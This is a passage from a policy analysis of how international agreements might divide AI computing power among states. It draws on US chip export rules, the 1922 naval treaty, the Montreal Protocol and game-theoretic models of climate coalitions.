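| AI services | The company and its home government | Block the country's users | Results it had already received |
| Money | The paying government or fund | Stop paying | Whatever it had bought |
| Downloadable models | Anyone with a copy | Stop releasing new ones | The old models, if it had chips to run them |

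Services are the cheapest option for a leading state to provide and the easiest to cut off, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. Chips are much more secure for the recipient, although the on-chip controls that Scher and colleagues want would narrow the difference. A control that assures the United States that nobody in Jakarta is training a forbidden system could also let it switch off a hospital's computer there. An international inspectorate could hold the keys to these controls instead, under rules that let it block training but never ordinary use.

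Timing adds to the risk, because a state that promised not to build a large AI industry would give up that chance at once but receive the benefits over many years. If the supplier stopped providing computing time after five years, the state might have few engineers and no place in the queue for chips. The agreement could then release the state from its own limits, but it would take years to make use of that freedom. A deposit would protect it sooner. For a promise of computing time worth $1 billion a year, the supplier might place $3 billion with a bank in a third country, which would pay the state if access stopped.

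A state can lose access even to assets it owns. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. A lagging state that owned part of an American data centre would have a legal claim to the income, but it would depend on American courts and regulators to enforce that claim. Accepting several kinds of benefit from rival suppliers would be safer than accepting a larger amount of one kind, though a rule like the one on "duplicative initiatives" in the draft US letter might prevent a state from accepting both American and Chinese offers.

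### What governments have endorsed

Support for a limit has come mainly from outside government. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others called for banning the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. The New Delhi Declaration does not commit its signatories to a limit.

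Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the next political agreement on AI, a "Manchester Compact". On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. The compact's announced subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. They do not include limiting compute or dividing it among states.

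Governments could apply all four to every country without deciding how much compute each may have. Independent checks might eventually produce better records of who holds AI chips, which any quota would need. The commitment to beneficial use could cover access for poorer countries, depending on how negotiators define it. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil and the African Union, so both leading and lagging states would take part, but most small states would have no seat of their own.

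## What happened when states were given unequal limits?

The closest thing to national compute quotas so far was a US export rule. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The United States imposed the limits as a supplier, without the agreement of the countries affected. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later, two days before companies had to comply. The best evidence of how states behave under unequal limits they accepted themselves comes from older treaties. A 1922 naval treaty fixed the size of five battle fleets, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

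### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports, can restrict chips made abroad because nearly all advanced ones depend on American designs, software or equipment. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy as many chips as they liked. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect BIS to refuse them a licence. The remaining states, about 150, could buy chips only up to a cap.

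AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) sets the cap at 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country for 2025 to 2027. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, converts the cap to 49,901 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $1.25 billion.

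The rule gave every capped country the same number of chips, whatever its population. India would have had one chip for every 29,000 people, and Tuvalu five chips for each person. Equal per-capita shares, at one H100-equivalent for every 480 people, would have given less to countries with fewer than about 24 million people and more to larger ones. Tuvalu would never have used its allowance, and the rule gave Malaysia no way to buy it.

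BIS counted only chips licensed from the start of 2025. A country that had bought early kept those chips and still received the full cap. There were also several ways to get more:

| Route | Who could use it | What it allowed in one capped country |
|---|---|---|
| Government assurances | The country's government | Up to double the cap |
| National approval | A company from any country not under embargo | About 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, for each company |
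| Universal approval | A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies | Up to 7% of the company's total compute |
| Small orders | Any buyer without ties to an embargoed country | About 1,700 H100-equivalents a year |

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips belonging to approved companies did not count against a country's cap. The cap of 50,000 therefore applied only to chips belonging to companies that Washington had not approved. The five American firms that own 71% of the world's compute could together have put about 850,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, seventeen times the national cap. They would still have had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and the 18 allies combined.

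As conditions of approval, companies had to remove Chinese AI chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, meet American security standards and open their records to BIS. A company with national approval also had to list its customers. CSIS expected many data-centre owners in capped countries to lease their buildings to American cloud companies instead, because they could not afford to leave them empty while they waited. Those countries would then still have had a good deal of compute, but American companies would have owned more of it.

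Using newer chips doesn't reduce the total computing a country may have under the cap, though CSIS also argues that the cap was tighter than it looked because 49,901 H100s have the same rated performance as only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. The bigger problem was how fast everyone else was building. The cap equals about 0.3% of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total in 2026, and if that total grew 2.5-fold in a year, the same cap would be little more than 0.1%. BIS planned to review the allocations every year for the period after 2027, but promised no increase.

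### Objections and rescission

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the favoured allies, even though goods normally move freely within the EU. Those left out included Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. CSIS suggests that Washington left out some dependable allies because it doubted they could stop chips from being resold to China.

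CSIS expected Malaysia to lose most. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, with nearly half designed for the latest AI chips. At 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that half could hold about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, more than fifty times the cap. Equal per-capita shares would have helped Malaysia little, giving it about 75,000. The American company Oracle would probably have exceeded the 7% limit with its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia.

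Some capped countries stood to gain from even a limited allowance, because buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, including the United Arab Emirates, had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip. The Emirates was also well placed to win approval for its companies. Malaysia had the same cap as the Emirates, but had not faced this restriction before.

Defenders of the rule often argued that few capped countries were serious contenders in AI. CSIS replied that forbidding a country to try is very different from telling it that it was never going to win. It predicted that capped countries would comply at first while looking for alternatives, such as Chinese open models or simpler chips of their own. The prediction is plausible, but the caps ended before anyone could test it.

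BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told enforcement officials on 13 May 2025 not to apply the rule. Its main reasons were the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status". CSIS had thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule. Because the caps never took effect, they provide little evidence of whether countries would have obeyed them. But the rescission shows how easily a supplier can cancel limits it never negotiated, and the capped countries had as little say in the cancellation as in the rule.

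### What replaced the country caps

For the next year Washington mostly made separate deals. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The Emirates had accepted security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. That is about a quarter of the country's GDP every year, so it may not invest the full amount.

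In March 2026 a draft rule leaked that would have required American permission for almost every export of AI chips, as Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported. The draft had tiers too, but they depended mainly on the size of the purchase:

- Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, or about 3,800 H100-equivalents, would get a fairly simple review.
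- Larger orders would probably need approval from Washington before the buyer could apply for a licence.
- If one company would own more than 200,000 GB300s in a single country, or about 760,000 H100-equivalents, the host government would have to take part in the approval.

Under the draft rule, the United States would have approved sales for the largest projects only to allies that made strict security commitments and "matching" investments in American AI, TrendForce reports, though the draft set no ratio for the investment. For smaller orders, French and Indian companies would have faced the same thresholds. Fudan University quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, who thought the draft could help stop chips from leaking but worried that the administration wanted worldwide licences as a bargaining tool against allies. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March,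 about a week after it leaked, and an official called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Three days later the department opened the next phase of its American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies could apply to sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The program sets no national shares. A country's compute would depend on what it could afford and on which groups the Commerce Secretary selected.

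A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally removed most of the Diffusion Framework, which BIS had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might pass them on to China. Qualifying American-based companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor could install in Malaysia without one.

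The November rule also limits compute by use. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100-equivalents, to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres already providing that much to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on chip shipments. By one estimate, Chinese companies have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s, so a threshold of 760 could affect many contracts.

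### A ratio for China

China faced different limits. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China more favourably, provided that laboratories in the United States tested the chips before export. Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as American customers did. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) calculates that this could allow up to 2 million sales. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so 2 million would more than double China's current stock, as estimated from the customs data.

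The article, published in April, proposes regulating China's total compute instead. The United States would sell China chips only as good as the best ones China can produce in quantity, and would limit the number sold so that America kept roughly eight or nine times as much compute. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, wanted a stricter test, under which sales would stop whenever the American lead fell below ten to one and resume when it rose above that ratio.

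Such a test depends heavily on whose figures officials use. The ratio is 7.2 to 1 in the customs data, so Moolenaar's rule would stop all sales. It is about 14 to 1 in the data on chip owners, which would let China buy some 360,000 more H100-equivalents before the ratio reached ten. AI Frontiers estimates between 9 and 12 to 1. Moolenaar suggested a yearly estimate by the intelligence agencies, but according to the article, one wrong figure could then open or block sales for a whole year. Even estimates of Chinese production vary widely. In 2025 the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

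A fixed ratio is a form of grandfathering for two states. If American companies doubled their compute, China's permitted total would double too. But the United States would control only the part it sold to China. If Huawei's production took China past the limit, the United States could stop exporting, but would then have nothing left to withhold.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could easily afford. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget. The American government invited the naval powers to a conference in Washington. On the opening day, 12 November, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they all immediately stop building and scrap 66 ships in service or under construction. The United States would give up the most, about 846,000 tons, compared with 583,000 for Britain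 and 449,000 for Japan. Because Hughes announced the freeze without warning, no country had time to start more ships to improve its position.

The treaty of February 1922 capped each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The caps for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3.

| | Tonnage kept in 1922 | Share of the five fleets | Eventual ceiling | Share of the ceilings |
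|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 28% | 525,000 | 31% |
| Britain and its empire | 580,450 | 32% | 525,000 | 31% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 17% | 315,000 | 18% |
| France | 221,170 | 12% | 175,000 | 10% |
| Italy | 182,800 | 10% | 175,000 | 10% |

The ceilings were close to grandfathering. Hughes argued that existing strength was the only practical basis for them, because any country could make a case for more if the conference discussed national needs. No country's share changed by more than three percentage points, and the largest change raised the American share to match Britain's.

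Existing naval strength was open to dispute, as a compute record would be. The Americans counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done, which helped them because they had so many under construction. Japan's experts replied that only ships ready to fight should count. They wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, because they considered 70% the minimum for defending Japan against a fleet that had crossed the Pacific. But American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60%.

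In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including Hong Kong, Guam and the Philippines. Without better bases, the American fleet would struggle to fight near Japan, so the 60% limit was less of a disadvantage than it seemed. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted to scrap as unfinished. Public donations, some from schoolchildren, had partly paid for the ship. In exchange, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones.

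The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio mainly because Japan would do worse in a naval arms race. American mills produced about fifty times as much steel as Japanese ones in 1920. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, objected on principle to a great power accepting an inferior ratio. Their disagreement divided the Japanese navy for the next decade.

The treaty stopped the race in battleships, but Hughes's plan to limit smaller ships as well had failed. France wanted more submarines than Britain would tolerate, and Britain then refused to limit the ships that hunted them. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked. The navies soon began building cruisers to those limits. By January 1930 Japan, which had a smaller battleship quota than the United States, had begun or completed twelve of these heavy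 cruisers, while the United States had begun or completed eight.

The cap on aircraft carriers did not count those under 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the carrier *Ryūjō* to be lighter than that. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 ended this exemption and extended national limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan then built torpedo boats of less than 600 tons, which were still exempt, and put so many weapons on them that one capsized in 1934.

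The London treaty gave Japan equality in submarines and about 70% of the American tonnage in several other classes, at least until 1936. Many Japanese officers still considered these terms a humiliation. In November 1930 an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died the next year. In 1934 Japan demanded a common upper limit for all the main navies. Britain and the United States refused, arguing that equal totals would give Japan control of the western Pacific because their own fleets had to cover several oceans. On 29 December Japan gave the required two years' notice to leave the Washington treaty, which ended that treaty for everyone at the end of 1936.

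The unequal ratio was a grievance, but it cannot explain the withdrawal by itself. By 1934 Japan had occupied Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and the officers who had supported the treaty had lost most of their influence. The United States had also built less than its quota for years, so Japan's actual naval strength was more than 60% of America's. But the treaty had no provision for raising Japan's share of battleships, however much its economy grew, so a Japanese government that wanted to keep the treaty could not tell its critics that equality would come later.

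### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe chemicals that people used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. They also damaged the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1986 the average American used more than a kilogram of CFCs a year, and the average Indian less than a hundredth of that.

In the Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, developed countries agreed to freeze their CFC consumption at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1998. This was grandfathering, because each country's limit was based on its past consumption. A country could also add factory capacity that it had already planned and begun, as long as its consumption stayed below half a kilogram per person. This provision suited the Soviet Union's five-year plan.

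Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay the cuts by ten years and increase their consumption up to that level to meet basic domestic needs. These terms were an early version of the differentiated responsibilities that climate negotiators adopted in 1992.

The ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person was high enough to threaten the whole agreement. Under it, China and India could together have used about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of what the world used in 1986. Neither joined at first, which left them with no limit. They objected that rich countries had caused the damage and now expected poor ones to buy more expensive substitutes, often from the same companies that had sold them CFCs.

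Governments answered this objection in London in June 1990. They agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of switching. If a factory making refrigerators with CFCs cost $10 million and one using a substitute cost $12 million, the fund would pay the $2 million difference. The first budget was $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more once other countries joined, mainly China and India. The United States had opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting.

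Developing countries also gained power over the money, with seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee. A vote needs a majority of both the donors and the recipients. In the London amendments, the parties recognised that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on finance and technology from rich ones. A developing country that did not get enough help could notify the other parties, who had to consider its case before taking action against it.

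China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. The fund was probably decisive, since both had demanded help and joined soon after getting it, but trade limits were tightening at the same time. Members had banned imports of CFCs from non-members in 1990 and were due to ban exports to them in 1993. They also planned to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. This mattered a great deal to exporters of such goods, including South Korea, which joined in February 1992. The dates alone cannot show how much each measure contributed.

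The per-capita ceiling mattered less than the negotiators had expected. When developing countries' own limits began in 1999, each country's baseline was its average consumption in 1995–97 or 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. China's baseline was about 58,000 tonnes, or 0.05 kilograms per person, and India's was about 6,700 tonnes, or 0.007 kilograms per person. The limits were again grandfathered, which gave China about seven times India's allowance per person. India accepted this, partly because both allowances were due to reach zero in 2010. The fund also paid China $150 million and India $82 million to close CFC factories, in instalments that depended on verified cuts.

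Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. Developed countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exemptions. There was some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, and later measurements showed that a large part came from eastern China. The emissions fell again after Chinese authorities took action.

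### How the cases compare

| | US country caps, 2025 | Washington Naval Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | None from the capped countries | Five governments signed | Every state eventually joined |
| What states with lower limits received | A chance to earn more chips | Limits on rivals' bases, and an end to a costly race | Payment for the cost of switching |
| Room to grow | None promised beyond a fixed cap | Very little in battleships | Ten years of growth, then a phase-out |
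| Substitutes | Chinese chips, rented computing and open models | Cruisers, submarines and aircraft | Other chemicals for the same uses |

In both treaties the leading states limited themselves. The United States scrapped more ships than anyone else in 1922, and rich countries began cutting CFCs a decade before poor ones had to. The Diffusion Framework, however, put no ceiling on America's own compute. Capped countries therefore had no American commitment to hold Washington to, and had made none themselves. The framework limited how many American chips they could buy, but they remained free to buy from Huawei or design their own.

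A compute agreement could use trade limits more effectively than the Montreal Protocol did, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas many countries could make CFCs. But the United States and a handful of its partners have most of the power to withhold those chips. If those countries alone decided who was complying, other members might be in much the same position as under the 2025 caps.

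Compensation would be harder to arrange for compute than for ships or CFCs. Distance helped Japan, because a fleet loses strength as it sails away from its bases. An American data centre can serve customers or support an army on the other side of the world almost instantly, so China could not rely on geography to make up for a smaller quota. It might instead want limits on how the United States used its compute, but that use would be much harder to inspect than a naval base in Guam. The ozone fund could compare the price of two refrigerator factories, but nobody can calculate so precisely what India would lose by having 3 million H100-equivalents instead of 6 million.

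Unequal limits were also easier to accept under the Montreal Protocol because the limits eventually fell to zero. India could accept a smaller allowance than China's for eleven years because both allowances would then end and their people would still have refrigerators. Under a compute quota, states would keep using compute indefinitely, so any inequality could last as long as the agreement, as it did with battleships, unless the formula changed the shares over time.

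Substitutes can make a limit easier to accept or easier to evade. Companies that had sold CFCs could sell the replacements, which gave them a reason to support the phase-out. Some of those replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut them too. When battleships were limited, navies competed by building cruisers instead. A quota in H100-equivalents might likewise lead companies to build chips with faster memory, which the usual measure ignores, or to put more effort into algorithms. Governments could revise the measure, as they did for ships in 1930, but each revision would reopen the argument about shares.

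A state could also break out of a compute agreement much faster than Japan broke out of the naval treaty. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the treaty's maximum size, in November 1937, and put it into service in December 1941. Its rivals therefore had seven years from the notice to respond. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that one developer completed a frontier data centre in about four months, and recommends a notice period of the same length for leaving an agreement. A state with a stockpile of chips and a reliable power supply might be ready before the other members had met.

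## Would any allocation rule draw in both leading and lagging states?

Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than its rivals in 1922 because its navy minister expected an arms race to turn out worse. Governments would judge a compute agreement in much the same way. A state has reason to join if

share of compute + gain in safety + payments and access + penalties avoided ≥ outside option

The outside option is what the state expects to have if it stays out. An allocation rule sets only the first term, so a state may accept a small quota if the other terms make up for it, or refuse a large one because it expects to do better alone. A cabinet deciding whether to sign would weigh all of these against each other, even though no finance ministry could measure them in one unit.

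Greater safety gives a state a reason to join only if it depends on that state's own decision. If the United States and China both limited their compute, Uruguay would be safer whether or not it signed, so it would have little reason to accept a quota for safety's sake, however much its people feared AI. Economists call this free riding, and much of their work on climate treaties is about how to overcome it.

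### When an agreement is stable

Because there is no world government to enforce treaties, Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, looked for treaties that states would keep out of self-interest. A treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett used two models, one in which states decide once whether to sign and one in which they deal with each other repeatedly. In both models, treaties could achieve little when many states shared a resource. A treaty could attract many members only where cooperation would achieve little more than acting alone.

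To illustrate the difficulty, suppose ten identical states can each restrain their AI development. Each unit of restraint by any state gives all ten a benefit of 1 each, and a state that restrains itself by *q* units loses *q*²/2 by doing so. Acting alone, a state chooses 1 unit, because a second would add 1.5 to its loss and only 1 to its benefit. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so in a group of three each provides 3 units.

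| States in the agreement | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

The largest stable group has three states. Each member gets 11.5 and would get the same by leaving, so it has no reason to leave. A state outside the group gets 15.5 and would get only 14 by joining. Every state would be far better off if all ten joined, since each would get 50. But a group of ten would not be stable, because any member could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine stayed.

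That assumes the nine would carry on. If the leaver expected them to give up too, it would compare 50 with 9.5 and stay. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, in *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*, find that much larger coalitions can last if states think ahead about how others will respond. Expecting others to give up is reasonable for the largest holders of compute, since the United States would hardly keep to a limit that China had abandoned, but not for Uruguay, whose departure would not make either country give up.

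A single defector could also do more damage with compute than with carbon. One country's extra emissions make warming slightly worse, but one country that built an uncontrollable AI system could cancel out everyone else's restraint and endanger itself as well. A government that believed this would have little to gain by leaving the agreement, but one that thought it could control the system would have more to gain, because its rivals would have stopped competing.

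### What models of climate treaties found

Real states differ in what they would gain and lose from a limit. *Permit Trading and Stability of International Climate Agreements* (Altamirano-Cabrera and Finus, 2006) divided the world into 12 regions and tested seven rules for allocating tradable emission permits. Two "pragmatic" rules required the same percentage cut from every member, a form of grandfathering. Five "equitable" rules followed principles such as equal emissions per person or ability to pay. Permit trading could increase participation, and the pragmatic rules worked better than the equitable ones. *The Role of Emissions Trading and Permit Allocation in International Climate Agreements* (Jakob, Lessmann and Wildgrube, 2014) describes the improvement as modest.

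Finus, Sáiz and Hendrix (2008), in *An empirical test of new developments in coalition theory for the design*, of climate agreements, also used 12 regions but divided money instead of permits. Each member first received what it would have had with no agreement, and the members then shared their joint gain according to a rule. Without such payments, no agreement that was open to every region was stable. With them, the result depended on the rule:

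| How members shared the gain | Most beneficial stable agreement open to all | World's net benefit over a century | Part of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By GDP | EU and China | $9.5 trillion | 24% |
| Equally | Eastern Europe, China and India | $8.1 trillion | 13% |
| More to poorer regions | China and India | $7.6 trillion | 9% |
| By population | Energy exporters and China | $7.2 trillion | 6% |

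The figure was $6.5 trillion with no agreement and $18.8 trillion with every region cooperating. The EU stood to gain a lot from lower emissions but could cut its own only at high cost, while China could cut cheaply but gained little. A deal therefore required the EU to pay China. The GDP rule gave the EU 90% of their joint gain and China 10%. Finus and colleagues found that these moderate payments could keep rich and poor regions in an agreement together, whereas the larger payments under the other rules replaced one imbalance with another.

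This is weak evidence for starting near the existing distribution. Even the best rule brought in only two regions and achieved a quarter of the possible gain. China also had just 3% of world GDP in the data, compared with about 17% today. The EU has about 18%, so the same rule would now divide the gain almost evenly between the two. The size of the payments seems to be what helped, and under any rule that size will change as economies grow.

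States may also insist on choosing their own limits, as they do under the Paris Agreement. Helm's *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices* (2003) compares the allowances states choose when they can and cannot sell unused ones. With trading, states that worry more about pollution usually choose fewer allowances, but states that worry less may choose more, so pollution may not fall. Similarly, a government with little fear of AI that planned to use 1 unit of compute might declare a quota of 3 and sell the other 2. Helm also found that states may fail to set up a trading system if all of them must approve it.

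Carbone, Helm and Rutherford were more optimistic after putting estimates for real economies into a similar model. In *The Case for International Emission Trade in the Absence of Cooperative Climate Policy*, they find that emissions trading agreements can be effective even if every state acts in its own interest, and that small groups pairing rich and developing countries often do better than larger ones.

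In *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities*, Eyckmans and Finus (2004) propose first giving each member what it could get by leaving while the others stayed, then dividing whatever remains. If there is a surplus, no member wants to leave, and the members can divide the surplus in any proportion without changing which agreements are stable. They could therefore divide it according to a fairness rule, but a rule that gave any member less than it could get by leaving would break up the agreement.

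The scheme is only "almost" ideal because a group sometimes has too little to give each member what it could get by leaving. In the ten-state example, a group of four would have 56 but need 62, and all ten would have 500 but need 815. Better sharing can't fix this shortfall, but it helps when states differ, because one may value the agreement far more than another. *Measures to enhance the success of global climate treaties* (Eyckmans and Finus, 2007) estimates that full cooperation without payments would make the EU $9.2 trillion better off and China $2.8 trillion worse off. The EU could cover China's loss and still gain $6.4 trillion, although China might demand more, since it could also benefit from other regions' cuts without joining.

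In *The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions*, Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues (2015) later compared several models and found that in most of them, payments designed to counter free riding could close much of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation. Barrett's pessimism therefore comes partly from assuming that states are identical and have nothing to trade.

Jakob and colleagues show how trading emission permits could bring in every state, and what this might cost. In their model, rich states value emission cuts highly, poor states can make them cheaply, and each state has a fixed duty to cut emissions. Take a poor state that gains 2 from every unit cut anywhere and can cut *q* units at a cost of *q*²/2. Alone, it would cut 2 units at a cost of 2. In the agreement its duty is 6 units, but rich states will buy permits at 10 each, so it cuts 10 units and sells 4 permits.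 Its net cost is 10, which is 8 more than before. Because the buyers cut 4 units less, its joining adds only 4 units to the world's cuts. These are worth 8 to it, so it is just willing to join.

The right duties can lead every state to sign, but rich states pay only for the benefit they receive themselves. Jakob and colleagues call the result a "broad but shallow" agreement, with many members but smaller emissions cuts than would be best for the world. They add that the duties needed may conflict with principles such as equal emissions per person. A shallow climate treaty still prevents some warming, but a compute cap loose enough for everyone to accept might prevent nothing if dangerous systems needed less compute than the cap allowed.

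*Environmental markets exacerbate inequalities* (Ambec, 2020) studies users who differ only in how much of a resource they can access. Each user must get at least what they could from the resources they already control. Among the allocations of rights that meet this condition, the more equal ones allow no redistribution between users. A lagging state that wanted more than it could obtain alone would need to offer the leaders something in return, which in a compute agreement would mostly be safety.

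None of these models includes military rivalry. Finus and colleagues count only the costs and benefits of cutting emissions, though they acknowledge that a sense of fairness or a deal on another issue, such as trade, could also influence governments. In their model, the United States has no reason to mind if China grows richer, but American officials would mind very much if China gained compute.

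### Three parties and 100 units

An example with made-up preferences shows how the terms interact. A leader has 75 units of the world's compute, a challenger has 15 and all other states together have 10, as in the May 2025 cluster data. Their population shares are 4, 17 and 79. Without a deal, they expect to have 75, 30 and 25 units. They value the extra safety from joining at 20, 10 and 1. The last figure is low because the leader and challenger could make the world almost as safe without the other states. Those states are assumed to expect 25 units whether or not the leader and challenger make a deal without them.

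| | Leader | Challenger | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota with *w* = 0.2 | 60.8 | 15.4 | 23.8 |
| Quota plus safety | 80.8 | 25.4 | 24.8 |
| Expected without a deal | 75 | 30 | 25 |
| Gain or loss from joining | +5.8 | −4.6 | −0.2 |
| Gain or loss with *w* = 0.5 | −15.5 | −4 | +20.5 |

With *w* at 0.2, only the leader joins. The challenger and the rest would join too if each were offered access to AI services or computing worth 5 units. The leader has only 5.8 units to spare, so it could not give up 10, but it could give up the 4.8 they need in total. It could also provide both 5-unit packages if doing so took no more than 5.8 units from it, or 58% of the packages' value to the recipients. AI services might meet that condition, because a company that has already paid to develop a system can serve additional users fairly cheaply.

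With *w* at 0.5, the leader refuses to join. The rest would have 20.5 units more than they needed to join, and could in principle give back 19.5 of them to satisfy the other two. But their governments would find that hard to explain at home after winning such a large quota.

Raising *w* slightly, from 0.2 to at least 0.203, would bring in the rest without any payment, and the leader accepts anything up to 0.28. No weight brings in the challenger. Even equal per-capita shares would give it only 17 units, or 27 with safety, because its share of population is close to its present share of compute. It would need something besides a formula that blends these two shares.

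The expectations add up to 130 units, but there are only 100. At least one party must be too optimistic, which makes a deal much harder. If all three scaled their forecasts down proportionally to total 100, they would expect about 58, 23 and 19 units. All three would then join without payments, whether *w* was 0.2 or 0.5. Agreeing on a forecast could therefore help more than finding a better rule, but it would be difficult because each side can gain in the negotiations by claiming that its prospects are good, and may sincerely believe it.

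### What would change the answer

The value governments put on safety has the most direct effect. With *w* at 0.2, the leader joins without payment if it values safety at 14.2 or more. The threshold is 14.6 for the challenger and 1.2 for the rest. If the challenger feared AI 50% more than it does in the example, it would also join without payment. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate would take AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke thinks such fears explain why states accepted nuclear inspections they might otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive.

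A shared fear of losing control of AI does more to draw states into a quota agreement than fear of a rival does. A government worried mainly about a rival's AI may conclude that it needs more compute itself, which makes staying out more attractive as well as making a limit more attractive.

Concern about relative military power makes agreement harder. The leader now has five times as much compute as the challenger, and would have 3.9 times as much under a deal with *w* at 0.2. If the leader expects its lead to last, the deal weakens it. But the challenger expects to have 30 units without a deal, which would leave the leader with at most 70, or 2.3 times as much, so the challenger sees the same deal as strengthening the leader. A payment can't restore the military ratio for both states, since any change in the ratio that helps one hurts the other.

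The form of compensation matters for the same reason. If the leader transferred 4.6 units of quota to the challenger, the ratio would fall to 2.8. Money for hospitals or access to medical AI would affect the ratio much less, so the leader might offer these more willingly and the challenger might want the quota instead.

A challenger that expects to catch up may sign and then leave. Japan left the naval treaty after twelve years with almost no increase in its share. Suppose the value of staying outside the agreement rises steadily for the challenger from 15 units to 30 over ten years. A quota of 15.4 plus safety worth 10 is better than staying outside at first, but becomes worse in about the seventh year. Raising the quota gradually to 20 would be enough to keep the challenger in. The leader could give up the extra 4.6 units and still be 1.2 units better off than outside the agreement.

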